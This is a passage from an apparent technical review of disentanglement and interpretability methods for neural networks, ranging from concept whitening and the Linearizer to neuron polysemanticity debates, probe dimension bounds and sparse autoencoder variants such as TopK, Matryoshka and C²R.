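The name of an axis can be misleading, especially in early layers. In the second layer, the images that most strongly activated the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The layer could not yet recognise airplanes, so the rotation aligned the axis with the closest available pattern.

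Correlated concepts, such as airplanes and sky, are harder to handle because whitening forces the coordinates to be uncorrelated. Łazęcka and Szczurek's calculation showed that uncorrelated coordinates cannot match correlated factors exactly. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping related concepts and making only the groups uncorrelated. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) similarly argues that directions should be orthogonal for independent concepts, such as "car" and "red", but not necessarily for a car and its wheel, since a patch showing a wheel also shows part of a car.

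A later version of the layer, in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), whitens labelled concept neurons together with unlabelled ones, which makes the unlabelled neurons less likely to duplicate the concepts. Whitening removes only linear correlations, so an unlabelled neuron could still encode a concept nonlinearly. The original two-step version is still used outside image recognition, for example in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025).

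Labels can also be used to find orthogonal directions without changing the network. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) fits a direction to each concept in a trained network and adds the penalty ‖CCᵀ − I‖², where the rows of C are the directions and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is 0 when the directions are orthogonal and have length 1. If its weight is too large, training is likely to return orthogonal directions that no longer match the concepts.

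Correlation between concepts also motivates these training methods. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives an example from CelebA, where beards and neckties appear almost only in pictures of men. Separately fitted directions for the two were nearly parallel, and moving a generative model's activations along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair. Making the fitted directions perpendicular may improve such edits, but it does not change the underlying activations.

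### Separating channels by their need for nonlinearity

Some work uses "disentanglement" to mean separating the simple parts of a computation from the complex ones. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, train networks of increasing depth to imitate the activations of one layer. They define the component of complexity l as the difference between what networks with l and l − 1 nonlinear layers can reproduce. The layer's activation vector is then the sum of these components plus a remainder. This sum resembles an additive representation, but each term can depend on every factor.

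He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Linear Feature Disentanglement for Neural Networks*, instead sort the channels of a layer during training. They ask whether some features become linearly separable before the end of the network and so need no further activation functions. For a layer with c channels, a small network G turns a random vector m of length c into

z = tanh(G(m)), with G(m) = FC₂(ReLU(FC₁(m))),

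where FC₁ and FC₂ are fully connected layers. Two masks then divide the channels:

mask₁[i] = 1 if z[i] > 0, and 0 otherwise

mask₂ = 1 − mask₁.

For an image x with layer channels F(x), the nonlinear part is mask₁ ⊙ F(x) and the linear part is mask₂ ⊙ F(x), where ⊙ multiplies each channel by its mask value. Only the nonlinear channels pass through further activation functions. The masks depend on m and not on x, so a channel belongs to the same group for every image.

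All channels start in the nonlinear group. Thresholding at zero would normally block learning, because a small change in z[i] usually leaves the mask unchanged, making the gradient zero. He and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which treats the gradient of the mask with respect to z as 1.

They added masks to two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-16. One ResNet-56 had masks in the last of its three stages and was trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. By the end of training, the first mask module had assigned more than 20% of its channels to the linear group. The table gives test accuracy in percent for this network and for VGG-16.

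| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 93.07 | 70.73 | 96.66 | 76.70 |
| ResNet-56 with masks in the last stage | 93.28 | 70.65 | 96.57 | 76.79 |
| VGG-16 | 93.04 | 72.54 | 96.53 | 80.64 |
| VGG-16 with masks | 93.40 | 71.92 | 96.41 | 79.69 |

These small differences have no error bars. The gain from 93.07% to 93.28% is 21 more correct images out of 10,000 in the test set, which is less than the sampling error alone, about 0.25 percentage points for each accuracy. Another arrangement of the masks in ResNet-56 reached only 92.22%. The results support the conclusion that many channels can skip an activation function with little loss of accuracy. They do not show that training found the right channels, which would require a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen channels.

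He and colleagues also used the masks for pruning. They connected the linear channels from the first mask module directly to the final layer, removed those from later modules along with their parameters, and trained the network for 40 more passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, this removed 5.4% of ResNet-56's parameters and 11.6% of VGG-16's, and accuracy rose by 0.11 points in both. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it removed 18.7% of ResNet-56's parameters, and accuracy rose by 0.21 points.

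Other methods in the same comparison removed much more. KSE, for example, removed 54.7% of the parameters of ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 while accuracy rose by 0.20 points. The pruning results also suggest that the linear channels may have been largely redundant rather than finished early, if the network works as well without most of them.

The mask separates linear channels from nonlinear ones, but it does not separate factors from one another. A linear channel can still mix shape with colour, and a nonlinear channel can encode colour alone. The paper's results are therefore not evidence of linear disentanglement in the sense used here, despite its title.

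### The Linearizer

The Linearizer of Berman and colleagues moves all the nonlinearity of a network into two changes of coordinates. Its form is

f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x)),

where g_x and g_y are invertible neural networks and A is a matrix. Training learns all three together. The function f is linear if one redefines addition for its inputs as u ⊕ v = g_x⁻¹(g_x(u) + g_x(v)), and similarly for multiplication by a number and for the outputs.

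The function x³ on positive numbers is a simple example. If g_x and g_y are both the logarithm, then log x³ = 3 log x, so A is the number 3. The new "addition" of two inputs is ordinary multiplication, and x³ is linear with respect to it.

The main advantage is that many steps can become one. Some image generators start from noise and apply a network a hundred times or more. If every step uses the same coordinate change and its own matrix, the matrices can all be combined in advance. Berman and colleagues did this with 100 steps. The Fréchet inception distance, which is lower for more realistic images, was 131 with the single combined step and 127 with all 100 steps. They acknowledge that both values are poor by the standards of leading generators.

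To test disentanglement, Linearizers were trained to imitate the encoders of a VAE, a β-VAE and a FactorVAE on dSprites. The copies had similar FactorVAE, SAP and DCI scores to the originals, and one β-VAE copy scored 0.10 higher than its original on the FactorVAE metric. These results show that the architecture is flexible enough to copy such encoders, but not that it separates factors itself, because the copies were trained to reproduce the original encoders' coordinates.

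The formula does not link the learned coordinates to factors. When g_x and g_y are separate networks, they can absorb almost everything in A. Berman and colleagues show that A could then be a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, which would only set how many dimensions pass through. We therefore learn little about a function from knowing that it is linear between freely chosen coordinates. To disentangle factors, the Linearizer would need an additional constraint, such as labels or known transformations.

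A Linearizer cannot represent every function. A linear map sends either one point or infinitely many to zero, so a Linearizer cannot send exactly three points to zero. It can still fit any finite training set, because the other points it sends to zero can lie away from the data. Invertible networks are also harder to train than ordinary ones.

### What each method needs in advance

| Method | Needed in advance | What determines the directions |
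|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and total-correlation variants | Length of the code, strength of the penalty | Largely the local principal directions of the data |
| Entropy-ordered flow | Strength of the penalty, level of added noise | Perpendicular effects on the image |
| Linear symmetry methods | Transformed examples, a way to split the transformations | The subspace that each transformation changes |
| Concept whitening | Examples of every concept | The labels, with uncorrelated axes |
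| Linearizer | A task or a network to copy | Nothing that concerns factors |
| Learnable mask | Class labels for the main task | Nothing that concerns factors |

The first two methods need no information about individual factors during training, but choosing their settings often requires it. Rolínek and colleagues chose β by the disentanglement score, which can only be computed when the factors are known. Galperin and Köthe tuned the VAEs in their CelebA comparison by the number of stable coordinates, which can be counted without known factors. However, PCA's high score on this measure shows that it can favour directions with no particular meaning.

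Transformations and labels remove more of this ambiguity, but only for factors that someone has already identified. Concept whitening aligns axes with the listed concepts and leaves the other axes free to rotate, so it is better suited to checking how a network uses known concepts than to discovering new ones.

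## When factor directions coincide with single neurons

Concept whitening uses labels to assign factors to axes, and the noise in a VAE favours some axes by accident, but most networks have neither. Since the next layer's weights can undo any rotation of the activations, there is no obvious reason for a factor to align with a single neuron. A preference for particular axes has to come from something that acts on neurons individually. One candidate is the lower limit of zero on activity, which applies to both the firing rates of biological neurons and the outputs of ReLU units.

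### The cost of staying positive

Suppose two independent factors e₁ and e₂ are uniform between −1 and 1. A code with one neuron per factor needs an offset of 1 on each neuron to avoid negative values:

z₁ = e₁ + 1 and z₂ = e₂ + 1.

A neuron's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Here that is 1/3 + 1 for each neuron, or 2.67 in total. Rotating the code by 45° gives

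z₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 + √2 and z₂ = (e₂ − e₁)/√2 + √2.

The variances are still 1/3, but the offsets increase to √2 because e₁ + e₂ falls to −2 when both factors are at their minimum. Each neuron contributes 1/3 + 2, for a total of 4.67. If activations could be negative, neither code would need an offset and both totals would be 0.67.

The same reasoning covers every mixture. A neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ needs an offset of |w₁| + |w₂|, whose square is w₁² + w₂² + 2|w₁w₂|. Mixing adds the last term, which is zero only if one of the weights is zero. Rotating by an angle φ adds 2|sin 2φ| to the sum of the two neurons' squared offsets, so even a rotation of 5° adds 0.35.

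Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, turn this into a theorem about networks that never observe the factors directly. It has four conditions:

- The factors are independent, with mean 0, equal variance and the same range from −a to a.
- The network observes x = De, where e is the vector of factors and the columns of D are perpendicular and equally long.
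- The activations are a linear function of the factors plus a constant, and none is ever negative.
- A linear readout of the activations reproduces x exactly, and its squared weights add up to a fixed number.

If a code meets these conditions with the lowest possible average squared activity, each neuron depends on at most one factor, and the neurons together represent every factor. Without the last condition, a network could keep halving its activations and doubling its readout weights until almost no activity remained. The published theorem required only finite readout weights and did not state that the code must be linear. Whittington and colleagues have since added a limit on the size of the readout weights and a requirement that the code be linear, because the result fails without them. The condition on D is less restrictive than it looks, because random mixtures nearly satisfy it when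 there are many observed variables and few factors.

Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent factors, penalising negative activations, squared activity and squared weights. With all three penalties, the hidden neurons specialised in single factors. Removing any one penalty produced neurons that mixed factors, and a sparsity penalty did not make neurons specialise. They then trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on the cubes of the mixtures. Only the later layers separated the factors, presumably because the early layers still had to undo the cubing and could not be linear in the factors. On 3D Shapes, adding a ReLU to the code of a β-VAE raised its mutual information gap.

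### Data that favour mixed neurons

The extra offset of the rotated code depends on one corner of the data, where both factors are at their lowest. If the corners are missing, the comparison can reverse. Suppose the factors are uniform on the diamond |e₁| + |e₂| ≤ 1. Each factor still ranges from −1 to 1, so separate neurons need offsets of 1. But e₁ + e₂ never falls below −1, and the rotated neurons need offsets of only 1/√2. Every neuron in both codes has variance 1/6.

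| Data | One neuron per factor | Code rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Square, negative activity allowed | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Square, no negative activity | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Diamond, no negative activity | 2.33 | 1.33 |

The diamond is a square turned by 45°, and the independent quantities inside it are e₁ + e₂ and e₂ − e₁. A researcher who had chosen these as the factors would find one neuron for each. The most efficient code depends on the shape of the data, whichever factors the researcher chooses.

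This example violates independence, but Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, show that dependence as such is not what causes mixing. They study a linear autoencoder with more neurons than factors that minimises average squared activity plus a penalty on squared weights. For two factors s₁ and s₂ with mean 0, each signed so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum, the cheapest code has no mixed neurons exactly when

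(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂·E[s₁s₂] > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for all nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. The right-hand side is the squared offsets of two separate neurons. The left-hand side is the squared offset of one mixed neuron, corrected for the effect of correlation on its variance. The strength of the weight penalty does not appear.

For uncorrelated factors with a minimum of −1, each factor gets its own neuron if the outline of the data, as traced by a rubber band stretched around the points, encloses the circle of radius 1 around the mean. The square meets this condition, but the diamond doesn't. Cutting all four corners off the square equally makes an octagon, and neurons mix the factors once the diagonal sides are less than 1 from the centre. At that point, the cuts have removed 17% of the square's area. If the factors are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse.

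Even strongly correlated factors stay on separate neurons if every combination of their extreme values occurs. For example, if the coloured shapes are coded as ±1, and 99% of triangles are red and 99% of circles are blue, shape and colour are almost the same variable. But the few blue triangles and red circles are enough to satisfy the inequality, so the optimal code keeps shape and colour on separate neurons. If blue circles never occur and the other three combinations are equally common, the correlation is weaker (0.5 in magnitude), but the inequality fails and at least one neuron mixes shape and colour.

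Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the inequality condition in linear autoencoders, where removing a single data point could switch the best code from neurons that each encode one factor to neurons that mix factors. Across many generated datasets, the condition predicted which codes would be mixed, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

The trend also held in the nonlinear networks tested, which the proof does not cover. One network received images with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. With a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, every hidden neuron responded to either region or position, but not both, when the two were independent. Excluding corner combinations from the data produced heavily mixed neurons, but excluding the diagonal, a more drastic change, did not. Correlations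 that kept the corner combinations caused less mixing than removing corners did at the same level of statistical dependence. The pattern was the same in a nonlinear autoencoder and in an image model trained on part of Isaac3D, a set of realistic rendered scenes.

The theory came from a puzzle about the brain. Some neurons in the rodent entorhinal cortex, called grid cells, encode an animal's location, and others encode its position relative to objects. Whittington and colleagues expect separate neurons to encode the two if objects move between environments, and the same neurons to encode both if objects always appear in the same places. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether rewards distort the firing patterns of grid cells. Dorrell and colleagues attribute the conflict to whether location and reward had independent ranges in each experiment.

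### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers had observed polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, in trained networks long before there was a theory of when to expect them. The best-known one, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) described another, in a small language model, that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition. Anthropic concluded that individual neurons are not natural units for human understanding, and many researchers turned to learned dictionaries of directions instead.

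Quantitative results seemed consistent with this. In the same 2023 work, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that automatically generated descriptions found about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. There were also early signs that network design affected interpretability. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of earlier research, reports that a different activation function raised from 35% to 60% the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis. The change may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find.

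### What activates a neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) disputes this evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. His main numbers come from preliminary audits of the neurons, or hidden units, in the feedforward (MLP) blocks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Each neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second weighted sum, so it can be positive or negative. Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

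Counting poles is more lenient than counting neurons. A neuron whose positive activations mark one topic and whose negative activations mark another counts as two clean poles. If 10% of poles fail, up to 20% of neurons have at least one failing pole.

The estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The auditing tool mistakenly listed "unrelated jobs" for this neuron because it looked only at preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata regards the percentage as a rough indication rather than a reliable measurement.

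The rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything*. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in that model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, and the network has not changed since 2023, so nearly all of the increase from 1.7% must come from better tools or a looser criterion.

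The main dispute is over how much of the result comes from the criterion for a single meaning. Cammarata argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, which appear in images of both. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision of the essay states that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the definition of a single meaning too loose and still finds several of the examples polysemantic.

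A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts new cases, because with enough ingenuity one can find a common theme in almost any list of examples. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, ran such tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on a given text. The second model was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, which is an easy contrast for a neuron with a narrow topic. A harder test simulated strong activations word by word from the description, and the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

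Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier units drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, rather than judging whether the neuron's inputs resemble each other. They grouped these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one whose effect far outweighed the others, but some were polysemantic. The descriptions work best for strong activations, which also matter most. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

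### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, judge neurons by their effect. As they explain in *Part 2*, an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer, so different inputs can change the size and sign of this contribution but not its direction. They interpret these vectors using the J-lens and test the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

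In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, shows how this can fit with the older findings. It is active in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the name "John". An existing automatic description, based on when the neuron fires, does not mention that name.

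The 1% and Cammarata's 10% measure different things. Shone and Dunlap count individual contributions, so a neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative would still pass, provided it never adds both at once. Their result is consistent with the observation that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but it makes that observation less important for understanding what a neuron does.

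The energy argument does not explain these findings directly, because gated neurons can be negative and ordinary training does not penalise activity. But the gate acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation of the activations would change what the network computes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, suggest that this is why neurons are useful units. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that preserve the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" when every other unit is fixed at its average activation. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the MLP block's output, which is not followed by such a nonlinearity.

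### One job per neuron, many neurons per concept

A neuron can represent a single factor even when that factor is spread over many neurons. In DCI terms, such a code is disentangled but not complete. The theorem by Whittington and colleagues allows this combination. Four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity and half the readout weight, produce the same output as the original with the same total penalty on activity and weights. The mutual information gap would be zero for such a code, so Whittington and colleagues introduced a score that measures only whether each neuron is specific to one factor.

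Language models appear to spread concepts across many neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to reproduce the model's choice of verb form almost perfectly, although singular versus plural is a single binary factor. That number overstates how many neurons encode the factor, because it counts a neuron again at each word position and includes neurons that only help to produce the verb. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so each could be interpreted even though no single neuron represented the fact itself. In their second paper, neurons selected for a harmful topic detected it better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, which is consistent with each neuron covering only part of the topic.

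Larger networks may spread a factor over more neurons. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes, and found one neuron for cars in general in a small network but many neurons for specific cars in a large one. In language models, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

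A neuron can respond to an easily described kind of input without its axis being a factor direction. In the tetrahedron, each of the four neurons responds to exactly one kind of input, such as red triangles, but each depends on both shape and colour, and the representation is not additive. Some of the neurons in Cammarata's essay seem to be of this type. One tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative, which combines an emotion, a price and a comparison. Examining single neurons cannot show whether they form an additive code; one would have to vary these ingredients separately and measure the activations of the whole layer.

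## Extracting directions from a trained network with sparse dictionaries

A feature here is a factor, such as a mention of a particular city, that is absent from most inputs and has some strength when present. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. Researchers try to recover the features with a sparse dictionary, which is a list of many more directions than the layer has dimensions. Each activation vector is approximately the sum of a few directions from the list.

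### Three features in a plane

Consider again three features in a plane, with directions a₁, a₂ and a₃ of length 1 at 120° to one another. If their strengths are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the activation vector is

y = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃.

The dot product of two different directions is −0.5, so a probe that uses a₁ as its weights gives

a₁·y = z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 0.5z₃.

When feature 1 is active alone at strength 1, the reading is 1. If feature 2 is also active at strength 1, the reading falls to 0.5, the same as if feature 1 were active alone at half strength. Changing the probe's weights doesn't remove this interference, because the three directions sum to zero. If a probe's response to feature 1 is +1, its responses to the other two add up to −1.

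### Why recovery is possible when few features are active

Adding the same amount to all three strengths (z₁, z₂, z₃) leaves the activation vector y unchanged, so infinitely many codes fit each y. Any two different codes that fit the same y differ in all three strengths. Two codes with at most one active feature each can differ in only two, so knowing that at most one feature is active is enough to identify it.

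If strengths cannot be negative, we can recover even two active features by taking any code that fits y and subtracting its smallest strength from all three. The result has the smallest sum of any non-negative code that fits y. For example, (1.2, 0.2, 0.7) becomes (1, 0, 0.5).

Compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, extends this method to m features in d dimensions. Its standard procedure, basis pursuit, picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute strengths among all codes that produce y. It recovers every code with at most k active features if d is at least a constant times k log(m/k) and the directions are suitable. It is sufficient that any combination of up to 2k directions has a squared length close to the sum of its squared strengths. Two different codes with at most k active features then cannot produce the same vector, because their difference combines at most 2k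 directions and so has nonzero length. Randomly chosen directions meet this condition with high probability.

### Features that are represented linearly but not readable linearly

Basis pursuit is not a linear probe, and the difference affects how many features fit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activation vector is a sum of one direction per feature, each multiplied by the feature's strength. They are linearly accessible if, for every feature i, some probe vector b_i gives b_i·y within ε of the true strength. For inputs with at most k active features, and up to constants that depend on ε, the number of dimensions is as follows:

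| Requirement | Enough dimensions | Dimensions that are always necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representation, any decoder | k log(m/k) | – |
| Linear representation and linear probes | k² log m | (k²/log k) · log(m/k) |

If the number of active features, k, is fixed, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, whether or not the readout is linear. But the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of k if the readout has to be linear, and only in proportion to k otherwise.

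The k² log m bound comes from assigning each feature a random direction and using that same direction as its probe. If every pair of directions has a dot product below ε/k, then k active features add an error of less than ε to a probe's reading. The dot products of m random directions in d dimensions are at most about √(log m/d), and setting this equal to ε/k gives d = k² log m/ε².

For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues consider the table of every probe's response to every feature. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. A known theorem implies that such a table has large entries off the diagonal when d is small. Applying the theorem to every large subset of the features yields many interfering pairs. A counting argument then shows that some probe responds to at least 2k other features with magnitude above ε/k. At least k of those responses have the same sign,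 and an input in which these k features are active makes that probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

The result requires each probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features. The parallelogram's factors were perfectly readable because their probes met this condition. The feature directions don't need to be nearly orthogonal to one another, and Garg and colleagues show that they can be highly correlated without requiring more dimensions.

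Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the gap with a million features (m), of which 100 (k) are active at once. Leaving out constants, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, while a typical transformer layer has 4,096. The 20,000 is not a proven minimum, because Garg and colleagues' lower bound holds only when the allowed error ε is above k^1.5·√5/√m, which is 2.2 here. Feature strengths lie between −1 and 1, so even a probe that always outputs 0 has an error of at most 1. With 14 active features, the bound covers errors down to about 0.12, and the formulas give about 160 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 830 for linear recovery.

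### How a sparse autoencoder works

Basis pursuit requires the feature directions, which nobody knows for a trained network. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from a large sample of activation vectors x. It also learns a fast way to find each vector's code.

The encoder multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a bias. A sparsity rule then sets most of the results to zero. With the simplest rule, a ReLU, the code is

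h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary D, whose columns usually have length 1, to give the reconstruction

x̂ = Dh + b_dec.

In the original version, training minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|h_i|,

where the second term, the L1 penalty, keeps the activations few and small.

Each dictionary entry has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually take the decoder vector as the feature's direction and the activation h_i as its strength. They name the feature by examining the inputs on which h_i is high.

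If only one of the three features in the plane is active, an autoencoder with no biases and with a₁, a₂ and a₃ as both its encoder and decoder vectors recovers it perfectly. For example, if feature 1 is active at strength 1, the encoder's weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the last two to zero. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the autoencoder identifies the right pair but gives each feature half its true strength.

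No encoder of this form gives the correct strengths for every pair. When feature 1 is active, its strength is a₁·y + |a₂·y − a₃·y|/3. The slope of this expression depends on which other feature is present, but a single ReLU unit has only one slope. Klindt and colleagues cite a general proof that such encoders cannot recover codes optimally, and evidence that encoders with more layers do better.

#### Penalties, fixed budgets and nested dictionaries

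The L1 penalty also shrinks the estimated strengths. If one entry alone accounts for an input, with true strength z and estimated strength h, the loss is ½(z − h)² + λh, which is smallest at h = z − λ. When λ = 0.1, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and features weaker than 0.1 disappear. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), describes this shrinkage and the related problem of dead entries. The gradient of a ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so an entry that never activates gets no training signal and stays inactive.

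TopK autoencoders replace the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Batch TopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so complicated inputs can use more entries than simple ones. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry.

Limiting how many entries can be active at once can still leave entries dead. In simulations by Chaudhry and colleagues with very similar feature directions, more than 95% of TopK's dictionary entries were dead. This was a severe test because they did not use the usual techniques for reviving dead entries. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.11% of TopK entries were dead on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

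Matryoshka autoencoders, named after nested dolls, arrange dictionary entries in nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own. The smallest group contains the first entries, and each larger group adds more, up to the full dictionary. In Jin and colleagues' version, the groups contain 1/32, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and all of the 65,536 entries. A small group can reconstruct the input well only if its entries represent common, general features.

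#### The three-step account

Sparse coding is the second step in Klindt and colleagues' three-step argument that interpretation should be possible. The first step uses linear identifiability results, which imply that a trained network represents the underlying features linearly. Sparse coding then recovers the features from this linear mixture. It alternates between two steps: finding the sparsest code that adequately reconstructs each activation vector with the dictionary fixed, and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search for each code with a single pass through the encoder.

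The third step tests the result. Since nobody knows a language model's true features, Klindt and colleagues propose measuring how interpretable the entries are, assuming that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of several. They cite a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues in which people had to find the word that did not belong in a list. Precision was 46% when the lists came from an ordinary factorisation of word counts, and 92% when they came from a sparse, non-negative one.

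However, interpretability is only weak evidence of correctness. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that automatic methods can produce plausible descriptions even for dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights. The first step also has a gap, because the theorem behind it does not cover superposition.

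Even a perfect dictionary of single features would leave some information out. Klindt and colleagues point out that a scene with a blue triangle and a red square has the same four features as one with a red triangle and a blue square, so the feature vectors for both scenes have the same sum. A network that distinguishes these scenes must represent something more than the sum.

### Splitting and absorption

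Sparsity can also favour entries that represent combinations of factors. On the axis-aligned square of coloured shapes, one dictionary has an entry for each factor value: triangle (1, 0), circle (−1, 0), red (0, 1) and blue (0, −1). Every input activates two entries, each at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. Another dictionary has a unit-length entry for each kind of input, along (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every input activates one entry at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ.

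Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second is sparser by either measure. Its codes for the four inputs form the tetrahedron, so the autoencoder has turned a linearly disentangled representation into one that is not even additive. Limiting the dictionary size can prevent this, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of factor values.

Researchers distinguish two versions of the problem in language models. Feature splitting divides one concept among several dictionary entries, so that "mathematics" becomes "algebra", "geometry" and so on. Feature absorption causes a general entry to miss some of the cases it should cover. For example, an entry for words that start with S might fail to activate on "short" because an entry for that particular word already encodes its first letter.

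Jin and colleagues explain both with the same calculation. Suppose a general feature and a specific one have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1. Two separate entries have a total activation of 2, while a single entry for the combination has an activation of 1.41. Under TopK, the combination counts as one active entry instead of two. But the combined entry's direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the general feature's direction, although the two original directions were perpendicular.

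Their method, C²R, adds a penalty on pairs of entries with similar directions. For each entry i, it finds the entry j with the most similar decoder vector and adds

ρ_ij² (‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖),

where ρ_ij is the cosine between the two decoder vectors, or zero if it is negative, and Z_i lists the activations of entry i across the batch. For perpendicular entries the penalty is zero. For the general feature and the combined entry, ρ² is 0.5, so the combination now has a cost that can outweigh what it saves in sparsity.

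The penalty does not solve the coloured-shapes problem, though. In the dictionary with one entry per kind of input, the cosine between any two entries is 0 or −1, so C²R would not penalise that dictionary.

Jin and colleagues compared C²R, which they added to Batch TopK, with Matryoshka and with OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder vectors directly. They trained five dictionaries of each type on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 100 active entries per token. Absorption is the rate at which the general entry for a word's first letter fails to activate when a more specific entry does. Splitting is the average number of entries needed to detect a first letter. The output score measures how well replacing the original activations with the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions, and its best value is 1.

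| Dictionary | Output score | Absorption | Entries per letter | Average cosine with nearest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.9621 | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| C²R | 0.9628 | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 |

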